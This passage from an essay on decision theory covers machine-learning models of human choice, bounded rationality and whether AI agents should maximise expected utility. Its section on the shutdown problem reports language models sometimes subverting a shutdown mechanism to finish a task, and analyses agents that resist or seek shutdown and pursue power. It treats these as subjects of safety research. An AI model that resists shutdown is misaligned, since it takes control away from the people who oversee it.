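Networks also predict well when people play against each other. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

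### How much is there to predict?

An accuracy of 81% is hard to judge without knowing how high accuracy could go. In 2019 Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors proposed a measure called completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A model that predicts no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as possible scores 1. The lowest achievable error is usually above zero, because people with the same information about two gambles choose differently. Researchers can estimate this minimum error by training a flexible model on a large data set.

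To apply the formula to the table, we use guessing as the baseline and the unconstrained network as an estimate of the best possible model. Guessing is wrong half the time, expected utility 18.59% of the time and the network 15.19% of the time. The completeness of expected utility is therefore (50 − 18.59) / (50 − 15.19) = 90%. Prospect theory scores 93% and the Mixture of Theories 98%.

These scores depend heavily on the baseline. If a crude rule could predict 75% of the majorities, measuring from that rule would lower the completeness of expected utility to 65%. The network is also only the best model found so far for these data, and a better one would lower every other model's score. Completeness is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same data with the same baseline. By either calculation, a single utility function for everybody captures most of what these models can predict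 about majorities, but the scores don't measure how well it describes the people in those majorities.

### Predicting a person instead of a group

Suppose 70% of people choose A over B. A model that predicts 70% is exactly right about the group. But the same 70% could come from a population in which 70 out of 100 people always choose A and the other 30 always choose B, or from one in which everyone chooses A 70% of the time.

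If we apply the 70% prediction to one choice by each person, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 in both populations. In the second population, no model can do better. In the first, a model that uses each person's earlier choice can predict the next one perfectly. We therefore have to measure completeness for individuals against how well their earlier choices could predict their next ones. A model can score close to 1 for groups while missing most of the differences between people.

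Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the Mixture of Theories to each participant. Its average squared error on new decisions was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory after the same adjustment. We can't tell from these figures how much of the remaining error is noise.

Researchers often have too few choices from each person to estimate her parameters well. Fitting one model to everyone ignores real differences, while fitting a separate model to each person can mistake noise for differences. A hierarchical model avoids both extremes by assuming that people's parameters come from a common distribution, whose average and spread it estimates from everyone's data. In a simple case, the estimate for one person is

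estimate = k × (her own data's estimate) + (1 − k) × (population average)

k = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the parameter across people, and E is the error variance of the estimate from one person's data alone. Suppose that loss aversion averages 2 in the population, with a variance of 0.25, and that a woman's few choices suggest a value of 4, with an error variance of 1. Then the weight on her own data, k = V/(V + E), is 0.2, and the model estimates her loss aversion at 2.4. If she makes four times as many choices and they still suggest 4, the error variance drops to 0.25, k rises to 0.5 and the estimate rises to 3.

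Pulling each person's estimates towards the population average usually improves predictions, because many extreme estimates are due to noise. But the model will treat someone who really is unusual as more typical than she is until she has made enough choices. The assumed shape of the population also matters. If half of the people have a loss aversion of 1 and the other half 3, a model that assumes a single bell-shaped distribution will pull everyone towards 2, even though nobody has that value. A model that assumes a mixture of two groups would work better.

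Neural networks can share information between people in a similar way. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small networks to individual animals and people who were learning from experience which options gave the most reward. Each unit holds a number that changes after every trial, such as how strongly the participant favours one option. Many of the best networks for animals had only one to four units, so the researchers could plot how each reward changed the animal's preferences.

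Small networks still have many more parameters than the usual models of learning, and needed 500 to 3,000 trials per participant to beat those models. The people in the experiments had completed only 150 to 200 trials each. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's choices, labeled by participant, and then trained a small network for each person to reproduce the teacher's predictions for that person. For one typical mouse, this method reduced the number of trials needed to beat the best conventional model from 3,000 to 350. Small networks trained this way also predicted people's choices better than conventional models in all three human tasks. But none of these tasks involved gambles with stated odds, so the results don't show that the method would work for choices like Allais's.

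### One model for many tasks

Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is an ambitious attempt to predict how people behave in general. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, an existing model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people and cover memory, learning and planning as well as gambles. Binz and colleagues used 90% of the participants in each experiment for training and tested Centaur on the other 10%.

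Centaur predicted these new participants better than specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the response a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These are geometric averages calculated from the reported scores. Centaur has no separate parameters for each person. It bases each prediction on a transcript that includes the person's earlier choices in the session, so it can adapt to them.

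Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate sequences of choices by itself. In a task that distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat choices that were just rewarded, its simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two, as the human participants did. A model that had learned only the average would have produced participants who were all similar.

Some critics suspected that Centaur mostly continues patterns in a person's earlier choices and makes little use of the task. Others found that, in a few experiments, it kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this more widely, using smaller models trained on the same data as Centaur. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their improvement over guessing without the instructions.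 When details such as prizes and results were also replaced with vague phrases like "some points", the models did worse than guessing. The models evidently use these details, although some of the drop may have occurred because the altered transcripts looked unlike anything in their training.

Model size mattered little on familiar tasks. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants, and all fourteen smaller models beat the best model without the extra training. But on 18 new experiments, only three of them beat it, and the larger ones did clearly better. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in familiar kinds of experiment, but not yet in new kinds. Measuring completeness requires such an estimate.

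Binz and colleagues report better results for Centaur itself on new tasks. It predicted people well when a familiar task had a new cover story, when a task with two options gained a third, and when the task was logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data. However, Oh and Gobet point out that each person in the data appears in only one experiment. A model trained on these data can learn how people differ within a task, but nobody can use them to check whether it predicts how someone who is cautious with gambles will behave in a planning task.

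Critics also deny that Centaur explains how people think. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same task in every experiment, completing a story about a participant, so it is not really a general model of how people perform many tasks. The same paper accepts that Centaur's predictions may become increasingly accurate. The objection therefore matters more for understanding choices than for forecasting them.

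### What flexible models cost

Explanation also matters for forecasting when circumstances change. In Hong, Fan and Wang's *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), 2,640 people played a supplier who could offer a promotion to one of two customers. They saw each customer's chance of buying and how much the promotion would raise it. Half of them also saw the resulting chances of making zero, one or two sales. Prospect theory predicted choices well when applied to these chances of sales, even for people who hadn't seen them. Hong and colleagues find it implausible that those people chose this way, because they would first have had to calculate the chances. A simpler formula based mainly on the customers' chances of buying described those people's choices better.

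Showing people the chances of sales changed their choices substantially. So a model that predicts accurately with one display may fail with another, even though the options are the same. Testing the model only on held-out choices from the original display would not detect this.

The more flexible a model is, the less we can learn from a good fit about how someone chooses. Ji-An and colleagues simulated participants who followed two quite different theories of learning, and small networks fit both kinds of participant about as well as the theories that had generated the data. A network's good fit is therefore not evidence for either theory until someone examines what the network is doing.

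Flexible models also need more data. Given only as many problems as the older experiments had, the networks of Peterson and colleagues predicted less well than theories devised by people. Cumulative prospect theory predicted better than the version of prospect theory that weights probabilities separately when data were scarce, but slightly worse when data were plentiful. The best model for a diverse population therefore depends partly on how many choices we have from each person. A simple theory that is wrong in detail may predict a new client's choices better than a flexible one.

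The Mixture of Theories is more accurate because it predicts that some people will choose dominated gambles. But even a perfect prediction of what people will choose doesn't show what they should choose, so the model's accuracy is no reason to recommend a dominated gamble.

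## Can bounded rationality explain both how people choose and why it is reasonable?

Theories of bounded rationality try to both describe and justify people's choices. People have limited time, information and computing power, so the way they choose may be the best way available to them. If so, a norm that took these limits into account could also describe people accurately, including people who choose differently from one another.

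The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. One of his examples was chess, where a perfect player would work through every possible continuation of the game. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, this would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon asked why we should expect everyday problems to be any easier. In their early work, he and the statistician I. J. Good, who raised the same issue, both kept expected utility as the standard for a perfect choice but objected that meeting it takes time and effort.

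### Satisficing

Simon suggested that people satisfice instead of maximising. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Suppose a woman looking for a flat scores each one out of 100 and has an aspiration level of 70. If the flats on her list would score 55, 72 and 90, in viewing order, she takes the second and never sees the third. If the 90 had come second, she would have taken it.

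Whether she should have kept looking depends on what a viewing costs her. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and there is always another flat to see. The next flat beats an aspiration level of a with probability (100 − a)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − a)/2 on average. So holding out for more than a is worthwhile only if

(100 − a)² / 200 > cost of a viewing

If each viewing is as bad for her as losing 4.5 points, the expected gain from viewing another flat equals that loss when she has found a flat worth 70, so her aspiration level is right. Someone who loses only half a point per viewing should hold out for 90. He will turn down flats that she would accept, even if they agree about what every flat is worth, and both are searching as well as they can.

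But this calculation requires knowing how good the flats on the market are, and Simon was interested in people who can't do such calculations, who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". In a later model by the economist Reinhard Selten, people have separate aspiration levels for goals they can't compare, such as quiet and a short commute, and move each level up or down depending on what is available. This is much easier, but it doesn't guarantee that they end up with the best levels.

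### Judging a shortcut by its results

Gerd Gigerenzer, who co-invented the priority heuristic, defends a different standard, called ecological rationality. On this view, a rule of thumb is rational if it serves a person's goals in the environment where she uses it, whether or not her choices satisfy any axioms. In the encyclopedia's analogy, a bird that picks insects off leaves does better than one that catches them in flight if most of the insects are on plants.

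A person can use one such rule, take-the-best, to guess which of two cities is larger. She first considers the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is a capital. If only one city is, she picks it and ignores everything else she knows. If the clue doesn't distinguish the cities, she goes on to the next most reliable clue.

Simple rules can predict well. In 1979 the psychologist Robin Dawes reported that comparing how often married couples made love with how often they fought helped predict how happy they said they were. All twelve unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, but only two of the thirty happy couples did. When data are scarce, rules that give every clue the same weight often predict better than regressions that estimate the best weights, because the regressions partly fit accidents in the data. In these cases, ignoring information improves accuracy as well as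 saving effort.

Even choices that look intransitive can pass this kind of test. An animal's current options may contain information about what food will soon appear or run out, and by using this information it can get more food through choices that seem circular. Tversky wrote in 1969 that a method that violates transitivity "may prove superior" once we consider how hard the options are to evaluate.

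But all these examples have a measure of success that doesn't depend on the person's preferences, such as a city's population or the amount of food. It is less clear what success means when someone chooses between a sure $3,000 (A) and an 80% chance of $4,000 (B). If it means earning the most money over many such choices, a rule that picks A is bad. But if it means getting what she prefers, we need to know her preferences before we can judge the rule. Ecological rationality therefore gives a good defence of many prediction shortcuts, but a weaker defence of choosing both A and D.

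### Counting the cost of thinking

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which again asks people to maximise something. It applies to the procedures people use to make choices. If H is the set of procedures that a person's mind can carry out, the best one is

h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

A decision procedure takes time and effort and keeps a person from thinking about other things, all of which count against it. A good procedure does well on average across the situations she normally meets, so it may still go wrong in an unusual one, such as a laboratory problem.

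Suppose that Omar and Pia each have to choose between two restaurants. One way is to recall a single evening at each and pick the restaurant where that evening was better. We can call this one mental sample, and suppose it identifies the better restaurant 70% of the time. Another way is to take three independent samples and go with the majority. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the better restaurant is worth $1 more, the average gains in cents, after subtracting the cost of thinking, are

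| Procedure | Right choice | Gain if a sample costs 5 cents | Gain if a sample costs 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| One sample | 70% | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 63.4 | 75.4 |

If a sample costs Omar 5 cents and Pia 1 cent, he should take one and she should take three. The two extra samples add 8.4 cents to the average payoff, so they are worth taking only if each costs less than 4.2 cents. Omar and Pia have the same tastes and equally good memories, but he will pick the worse restaurant on 30% of evenings and she will on 21.6%. They will often choose differently, and by this standard both are choosing well.

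A single norm can cover people whose choices differ for a reason that expected utility theory leaves out. Under that norm, some mistakes can also be excusable. Even if Omar picks the worse restaurant tonight, he used the right procedure.

The procedure in this example explains errors, but the same kind of procedure doesn't explain the common ratio effect. Suppose a woman imagines playing each gamble once and takes whichever pays more. B pays $4,000 in 80% of imagined plays, so she takes A only 20% of the time. C is a 25% chance of $3,000 and D a 20% chance of $4,000. D pays more in 20% of imagined plays, C pays more in another 20%, and neither pays anything in the remaining 60%. If she tosses a coin when neither pays, she takes C half the time overall. If people chose this way, more of them would choose C than A, the opposite of the usual effect. We could repair the model by assuming that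 people imagine failure more often than it happens, perhaps because overlooking a disaster is dangerous. That may be true, but it adds another adjustable assumption to the model.

### Do the same patterns appear without risk?

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns that prospect theory describes come from the difficulty of valuing gambles rather than from their risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes with money inside. In some tasks, the gambles, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In others, which Oprea calls mirrors, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes. If 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 are empty, the gamble is a 90% chance of $25 and its mirror is $22.50 for certain, so anyone who values the mirror at a different amount is making a mistake.

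The 184 participants in the main experiment valued mirrors much as they valued gambles. The fourfold pattern of taking and avoiding risks was 97% as strong with mirrors as with gambles, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly with gambles also tended to show them more strongly with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% showed the patterns with gambles but not with mirrors. Using four boxes instead of 100 made the sums easier but had little effect, so Oprea thinks people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly more than the arithmetic. He leaves open whether this was the best use of their effort.

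A resource-rational person should think harder when more is at stake. When Oprea offered students five times the usual payments, the fourfold pattern was indeed weaker in both kinds of task. But the students also had more training than the online participants, so the higher payments may not be the reason.

In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) objected that 75% of participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions and that these participants' valuations were very noisy. In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, an announcement of a revised version, they argue that such noise can itself produce the fourfold pattern and the correlation between gambles and mirrors.

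Suppose that 60% of people value every mirror correctly and the other 40% name a random amount between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50, but the average answer is 0.6 × 2.50 + 0.4 × 12.50 = $6.50. The mirror of a 90% chance is worth $22.50, but the average answer is $18.50. These averages make it look as though people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, even though nobody does. If the people who answer at random about mirrors also do so about gambles, errors in the two tasks will be correlated.

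Banki and colleagues found that the participants who made no comprehension errors mostly valued mirrors correctly, but valued gambles as prospect theory describes. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that this was true of median valuations but not of average ones. Even in this group, average valuations of mirrors departed from the correct amounts in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of gambles and mirrors were still correlated. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that participants made fewer errors as they went on. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, addressed the dispute over medians.

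In the example with random answers, the median is correct for both mirrors, while the average is wrong. Nine tenths of the random answers about the first mirror are too high, the error that prospect theory predicts. So Oprea's averages could reflect a few careless people. But a median can also hide a real bias that affects 40% of people. Running a new experiment with less confusion would be better.

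Bernheim and colleagues did so with 1,200 people, using bags of tickets and Oprea's payment rules. During the riskless tasks, half of the participants saw a reminder that there was no risk. In each task, someone who always took the higher average payment would choose the simple sure amount half the time. The table gives results from the kind of task each person did first.

| Instructions | Took the sure amount over a gamble | Took it over a riskless sum | Wrong choices in riskless tasks |
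|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| With the reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |

With the reminder, people still made many mistakes in the riskless tasks, but the mistakes hardly favoured the sure amount, so complexity didn't make people look nearly as cautious as they were with real gambles. People who reported using mental shortcuts with gambles took the sure amount 78% of the time, compared with 76% for those who reported none, so shortcuts don't seem to explain the caution either. Some people may instead treat a difficult sum as if it were a gamble, because they find gambles easier to judge by feel. That is also a shortcut, but it wouldn't mean their choices between real gambles are mistaken.

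In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), the economist Peter Wakker argues that even if Oprea's findings held up, they would support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, so they had reason to expect similar patterns without risk. They also wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". In his *Reply to Data Colada*, a blog that had covered the criticism, Oprea denies that he wants to replace prospect theory with complexity. The two sides can therefore agree that prospect theory describes many people's choices, but they disagree about why people choose this way, which affects whether a government or an adviser should respect those choices.

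### Hard comparisons

Complexity can also affect people who understand exactly what they are valuing. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026), 252 people valued gambles that included a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. When people were asked what prize would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as the 2% chance of $30, their average answer was more than $3, which suggests that they preferred the 2% chance. When they were asked what chance of $30 would be as good as the 20% chance of $3, their average answer was more than 2%, which suggests that they preferred the 20% chance. With a 16% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $24, the average answers were below $24 and 16%, which again implied opposite preferences.

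Shubatt and Yang attribute this to the difficulty of the comparisons. A 20% chance of $30 is obviously better than a 2% chance of $30, and a 20% chance of nothing is obviously worse. For any prize in between, people have to weigh a better chance against a smaller prize. In their model, people who are unsure give an answer nearer the middle of this range. This raises answers that would otherwise be $3, near the bottom of the range, and lowers those that would otherwise be $24, near the top.

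The model assumes that people's underlying preferences obey expected utility theory. Combined with this kind of noise, that assumption reproduces the usual pattern of probability weighting and the lack of an average common ratio preference in the valuations that McGranaghan and colleagues collected in 2024. The model doesn't reproduce everything, so Shubatt and Yang don't claim to have vindicated expected utility. They conclude that we can learn little about a person's attitude to risk from a single valuation, but can learn more from the difference between two equally difficult valuations. The paired valuations of McGranaghan and colleagues meet this condition. Bruhin and colleagues sorted people by comparing gambles with sure amounts, so some of the people they classified as prospect theory types may just have found those comparisons hard.

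*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) also makes complexity part of a gamble's value, which depends on the gamble's expected utility and on how different its possible outcomes seem to the person. A number λ measures how much she dislikes this complexity, or likes it if λ is negative. Two people with the same utility for money can then differ in how much risk they take. If λ is large and utility doesn't rise steeply enough with money, the person may choose dominated gambles, as Leo did when his penalty for variability made him refuse a free ticket. But we can't tell from λ whether someone avoids complex gambles because they take effort to understand or because she would dislike them even after thinking them through.

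### Could any choice count against bounded rationality?

Critics complain that nobody can refute a theory of this kind, because its defenders can set the costs after seeing the choices. Omar's choices are optimal at some cost per sample whether he picks the better restaurant 50%, 70% or 78.4% of the time. If he is right 70% of the time, we can infer that a sample costs him between 4.2 and 20 cents. We would infer a lower cost at 78.4% and a higher one at 50%.

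The set of available procedures is just as easy to adjust. If Omar could stop as soon as two samples agree, he would be right as often as with three samples but would need only 2.42 on average, because the first two agree 58% of the time. His average gain would be 78.4 − 12.1 = 66.3 cents, which is more than the 65 cents he gets from one sample. Taking one sample is therefore his best choice only if his mind can't carry out this procedure. If it can, he loses an average of 1.3 cents an evening. Pia's three samples are also best only because the table stops there. If she could follow the majority of any odd number of samples, she would do best with eleven, which would make her right 92.2% of the time and leave her with 81.2 cents on average.

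In Lieder and Griffiths's method, a researcher whose model fails to predict people's behavior can revise its assumptions about the mind or the problem and try again. This is a sensible way to study the mind, but the choices used to revise the assumptions can't also be evidence that people choose optimally. Redescribing outcomes to save expected utility raises a similar problem, with a similar remedy. We should estimate the cost of thinking from one set of choices and use it to predict others. If each sample really costs Omar 5 cents and his only options are those in the table, he should switch to three samples once the better restaurant is worth about $1.19 more. If he still picks the better restaurant only 70% of the time when the difference is $2, this account of him is wrong, unless his cost per sample has risen.

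Another problem is that finding the best procedure takes thought. Savage raised this in 1967 with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what she already knows, so expected utility theory requires her to calculate it, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. Savage asked whether the theory could take the effort of thinking into account without leading to a paradox. He suspected that it couldn't, but was unable to prove it. She has to think about whether the calculation is worthwhile, and then think more to decide how long to spend on that question.

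The usual answer is that people acquire good procedures through evolution or experience, without having to work out which is best. This is plausible for restaurants, where Omar gets feedback after every meal, but less so for a choice people make only once, such as whether to have an operation. This answer also makes the norm harder to follow deliberately, since Omar would need to know how accurate each procedure is. An adviser can help by doing the calculation once, as Ann's friend did with the umbrella.

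Finally, resource-rational analysis still relies on expected utility, because the first part of its formula is the expected utility of the result. According to the encyclopedia, many economists regard boundedly rational people as utility maximisers once their constraints are clear. Someone who rejects expected utility as a norm can therefore reject this formula too. Suppose Omar follows Buchak's theory, again with r(p) = p². One sample is then worth 0.7² − 0.05 = 0.44 to him, while three are worth 0.784² − 0.15 = 0.46. He should take three samples, whereas under the original formula he should take one. How long he ought to think depends on which attitudes to risk are reasonable, so resource-rational analysis can't settle the argument about Allais's choices.

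Bounded rationality is more promising for the inconsistent rankings and dominated purchases in the budget experiments, because avoiding them may not be worth the effort when the stakes are small. It has more trouble with people who firmly prefer A and D, because the gambles are simple and people who understand the odds show the effect at least as strongly as others. Even for the budget experiments, we would need to measure separately how much people value saving mental effort. If a student wastes 10% of her budget, we can't tell from her purchases alone whether she is saving effort that is worth more to her or using a bad shortcut.

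## Should an artificial agent maximise expected utility if people do not?

Saving effort does little to justify a machine's choice of a dominated gamble, because software needs very little computation to multiply a few probabilities by a few utilities. But we might make three different claims about machines and expected utility theory. The first is that a perfectly rational agent of any kind would satisfy the axioms. The second is a prediction that AI systems will come to satisfy them as they become more capable. The third is advice that designers should build systems that satisfy them. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the advice, for instance because she thinks such systems would be dangerous.

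None of these claims is about how people choose, so evidence about people can't refute them directly, but some of it weakens them. People like Allais, who understood the argument for the independence axiom and rejected it, somewhat weaken the claim about ideals. The careless purchases in the budget experiments don't, since hardly anyone would defend them. The prediction looks less certain because people run companies and prove theorems while violating the axioms. This is weak evidence, since developers can train machines out of habits that people keep. The advice is most doubtful when a machine acts for someone else. If a client has thought carefully and still gives extra weight to certainty, an agent that maximises expected utility will sometimes take gambles for her that she would have refused.

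### The coherence argument

The best-known argument for the prediction is that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited, like the traveller who paid for three swaps and ended up with her original ticket. Riley Harris traces this argument about AI to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on the website Arbital. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, sets it out roughly as follows:

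1. Unless an agent's choices fit expected utility theory, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, their choices will fit expected utility theory.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

Training might make the second step true. If an agent's behaviour guarantees that it loses money, training will penalise that behaviour until it disappears. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions this defence but is sceptical of it. One weakness is that training can remove only the losses that occur during it, and a machine, like most people with cyclic preferences, might never meet a dealer who exploits it. But a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every copy, so people have more reason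 to look for such tricks.

The philosopher Adam Bales disputes the whole argument in a paper that Harris summarises. He denies that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of an agent that did maximise it. Tarsney's results partly support the last point. He finds some truth in the claim that agents that maximise expected utility will seek power whatever their goals are, but he also proves that in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about its goals. That claim is a more useful prediction for agents that have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

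The argument is also weaker for independence than for transitivity. The dealer with the vouchers couldn't make money from a resolute chooser. People find it hard to stay resolute, but a designer can program a machine to carry out its plans. Such a machine could follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory without paying the dealer anything.

### Does any behaviour fail to fit?

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah objects that we would learn very little from the conclusion even if it were true. A cleaning robot that spins on the spot all day is maximising expected utility if its utility is 1 for a day spent spinning and 0 for any other day. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that some utility function ranks whatever an agent did above everything else it could have done. Even a robot that pays for three swaps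 and ends up with its original ticket would be maximising expected utility if it valued making those swaps.

This is Broome's emptiness problem again. The theory rules something out only if we limit what utility can depend on, for example to the ticket and money the robot has at the end. The coherence argument needs such a limit, because otherwise nothing counts as a loss. The axioms don't supply one, so we have to know, or assume, what the agent cares about.

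*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) replies that the arguments still give a reason to expect advanced AI to become more goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. This is plausible for systems that people build to carry out tasks. If a company's purchasing agent keeps paying for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, the company will want to fix it. But the pressure to fix it comes from the company's aims, and it stops once the remaining waste is too small for anyone to notice.

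### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the first step. He argues that no theorem establishes that an agent who violates an axiom will pursue a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, did not prove this. Thornley's main counterexample is an agent that violates completeness.

Suppose a software agent books travel for a client who hasn't said how she weighs speed against comfort. It can book

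- a train ticket with a reserved seat
- a train ticket without a seat
- a flight

The agent prefers the train with a seat to the train without one, but has no preference between the flight and either train ticket. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because if the flight were exactly as good as each train ticket, the two train tickets would be as good as each other. No assignment of utilities can represent these preferences, because the flight would need the same utility as two tickets whose utilities differ.

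Suppose the agent holds the train ticket with a seat. Someone offers to swap it for the flight, and the agent agrees, since it has no preference between the two. The same person then offers to swap the flight for the train ticket without a seat, and the agent agrees again. It now has a worse ticket than it started with, although it had no preference against either swap.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the train ticket with a seat, it refuses the one without a seat and keeps the flight. To follow this extra rule, the booking agent has to remember what it turned down, but it never has to act against a preference, because it has none between the flight and the train without a seat. The resolute traveller, by contrast, had to turn down Amsterdam although she preferred it to the ticket in her hand.

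The rule works, but in practice it may also fill some of the gaps. Suppose the client is making two trips. On the first, flying would save five hours and the train would add one point of comfort. On the second, flying would save one hour and the train would add five points.

| First trip | Second trip | Hours saved | Comfort gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Flight | 6 | 0 |
| Flight | Train | 5 | 5 |
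| Train | Flight | 1 | 1 |
| Train | Train | 0 | 6 |

Taking the train first and then flying is worse in both hours and comfort than flying first and then taking the train. If the agent applies its rule to the totals, it will never do this. But each of the other three plans is consistent with some fixed rate of exchange between hours and comfort. With more trips, the agent would have to act more and more as if it had such a rate, although its preferences don't determine which one. Thornley is right that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and avoid sure losses. An observer who saw only its bookings might still find a utility function that fits them.

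There are other reasons to allow gaps in an agent's preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that standard theory doesn't cover how people should choose when they can't compare two goods, although this happens all the time. They argue for revising the theory so that it does. An agent with gaps could also ask its client about the comparisons she hasn't settled, instead of settling them for her.

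### Designing an agent that accepts being switched off

Some researchers want to make machines safer by deliberately designing them to violate the axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises a result Thornley proved about agents with a shutdown button. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to stop people pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

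A designer could try to leave a gap in the agent's preferences, so that it favours neither finishing its task nor being switched off halfway. The agent would then have no reason to use resources to protect the off button or to press it. But it might still do either if doing so took no resources.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead. Their agent ranks options first by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and compares how well they do the task only if they tie. It obeys even if evading shutdown would be worth a million points on the task and obeying would be worth nothing. But when obedience is uncertain, an agent that ranks options by their chance of disobedience will give up everything the task could achieve to lower that chance from one in a billion to zero. Continuity rules out preferences like this, so a designer who drops the axiom has to decide which small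 risks the agent may ignore.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether agents must violate the axioms to accept shutdown. An agent that cares about human preferences would regard finishing a task against orders as a different outcome from finishing it with permission. It would also treat an order to shut down as evidence that something has gone wrong, since people are more likely to switch a machine off when something has. It could therefore have complete preferences and still accept shutdown. But this argument assumes that the agent cares about what people want, and people need the off switch partly because it might not.

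### What an agent can't compute

Even a fast computer can't satisfy the axioms exactly in every problem. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and an agent with fully consistent beliefs needs probabilities that fit all of them. If it also has to respect logic, it must be certain of every mathematical fact that follows from what it knows, like the remote digit of π in Savage's example.

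Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a weaker standard called logical induction. The agent gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as if it were a share, and changes the prices as it discovers proofs. Traders may exploit the agent for a while, but the standard requires that no trader with limited computing power and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from these prices. An agent that meets this standard can treat each possible value of a remote digit as equally likely until it has calculated the digit.

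Even a theoretical agent with unlimited time can face ambiguity. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that maximises expected reward by considering every computer program that might predict its surroundings. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no procedure can exclude them all. The agent's probabilities therefore add up to less than 1. We can treat the missing part as the chance that the agent ceases to exist, or as ignorance about what will happen next. Under the second interpretation, the agent has a range of possible probabilities, as people do in Ellsberg's problem, so it needs a rule for ambiguity as well as a utility function.

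These limits weaken the advice without refuting the claim about ideals. A designer has to choose which inconsistencies to remove first, and removing them takes computing power that could be used for something else.

### Testing language models for consistency

We can find out whether capable systems satisfy the axioms by testing existing ones. Language models suit such tests because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes three tests that don't require correct answers for comparison.

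One test checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain. A bettor who relied on those probabilities would accept a price of 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would pay $1.10 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Andrews measures the inconsistency by the seller's guaranteed profit per dollar of ticket face value, which here is 10 cents on $2, or 5 cents per dollar.

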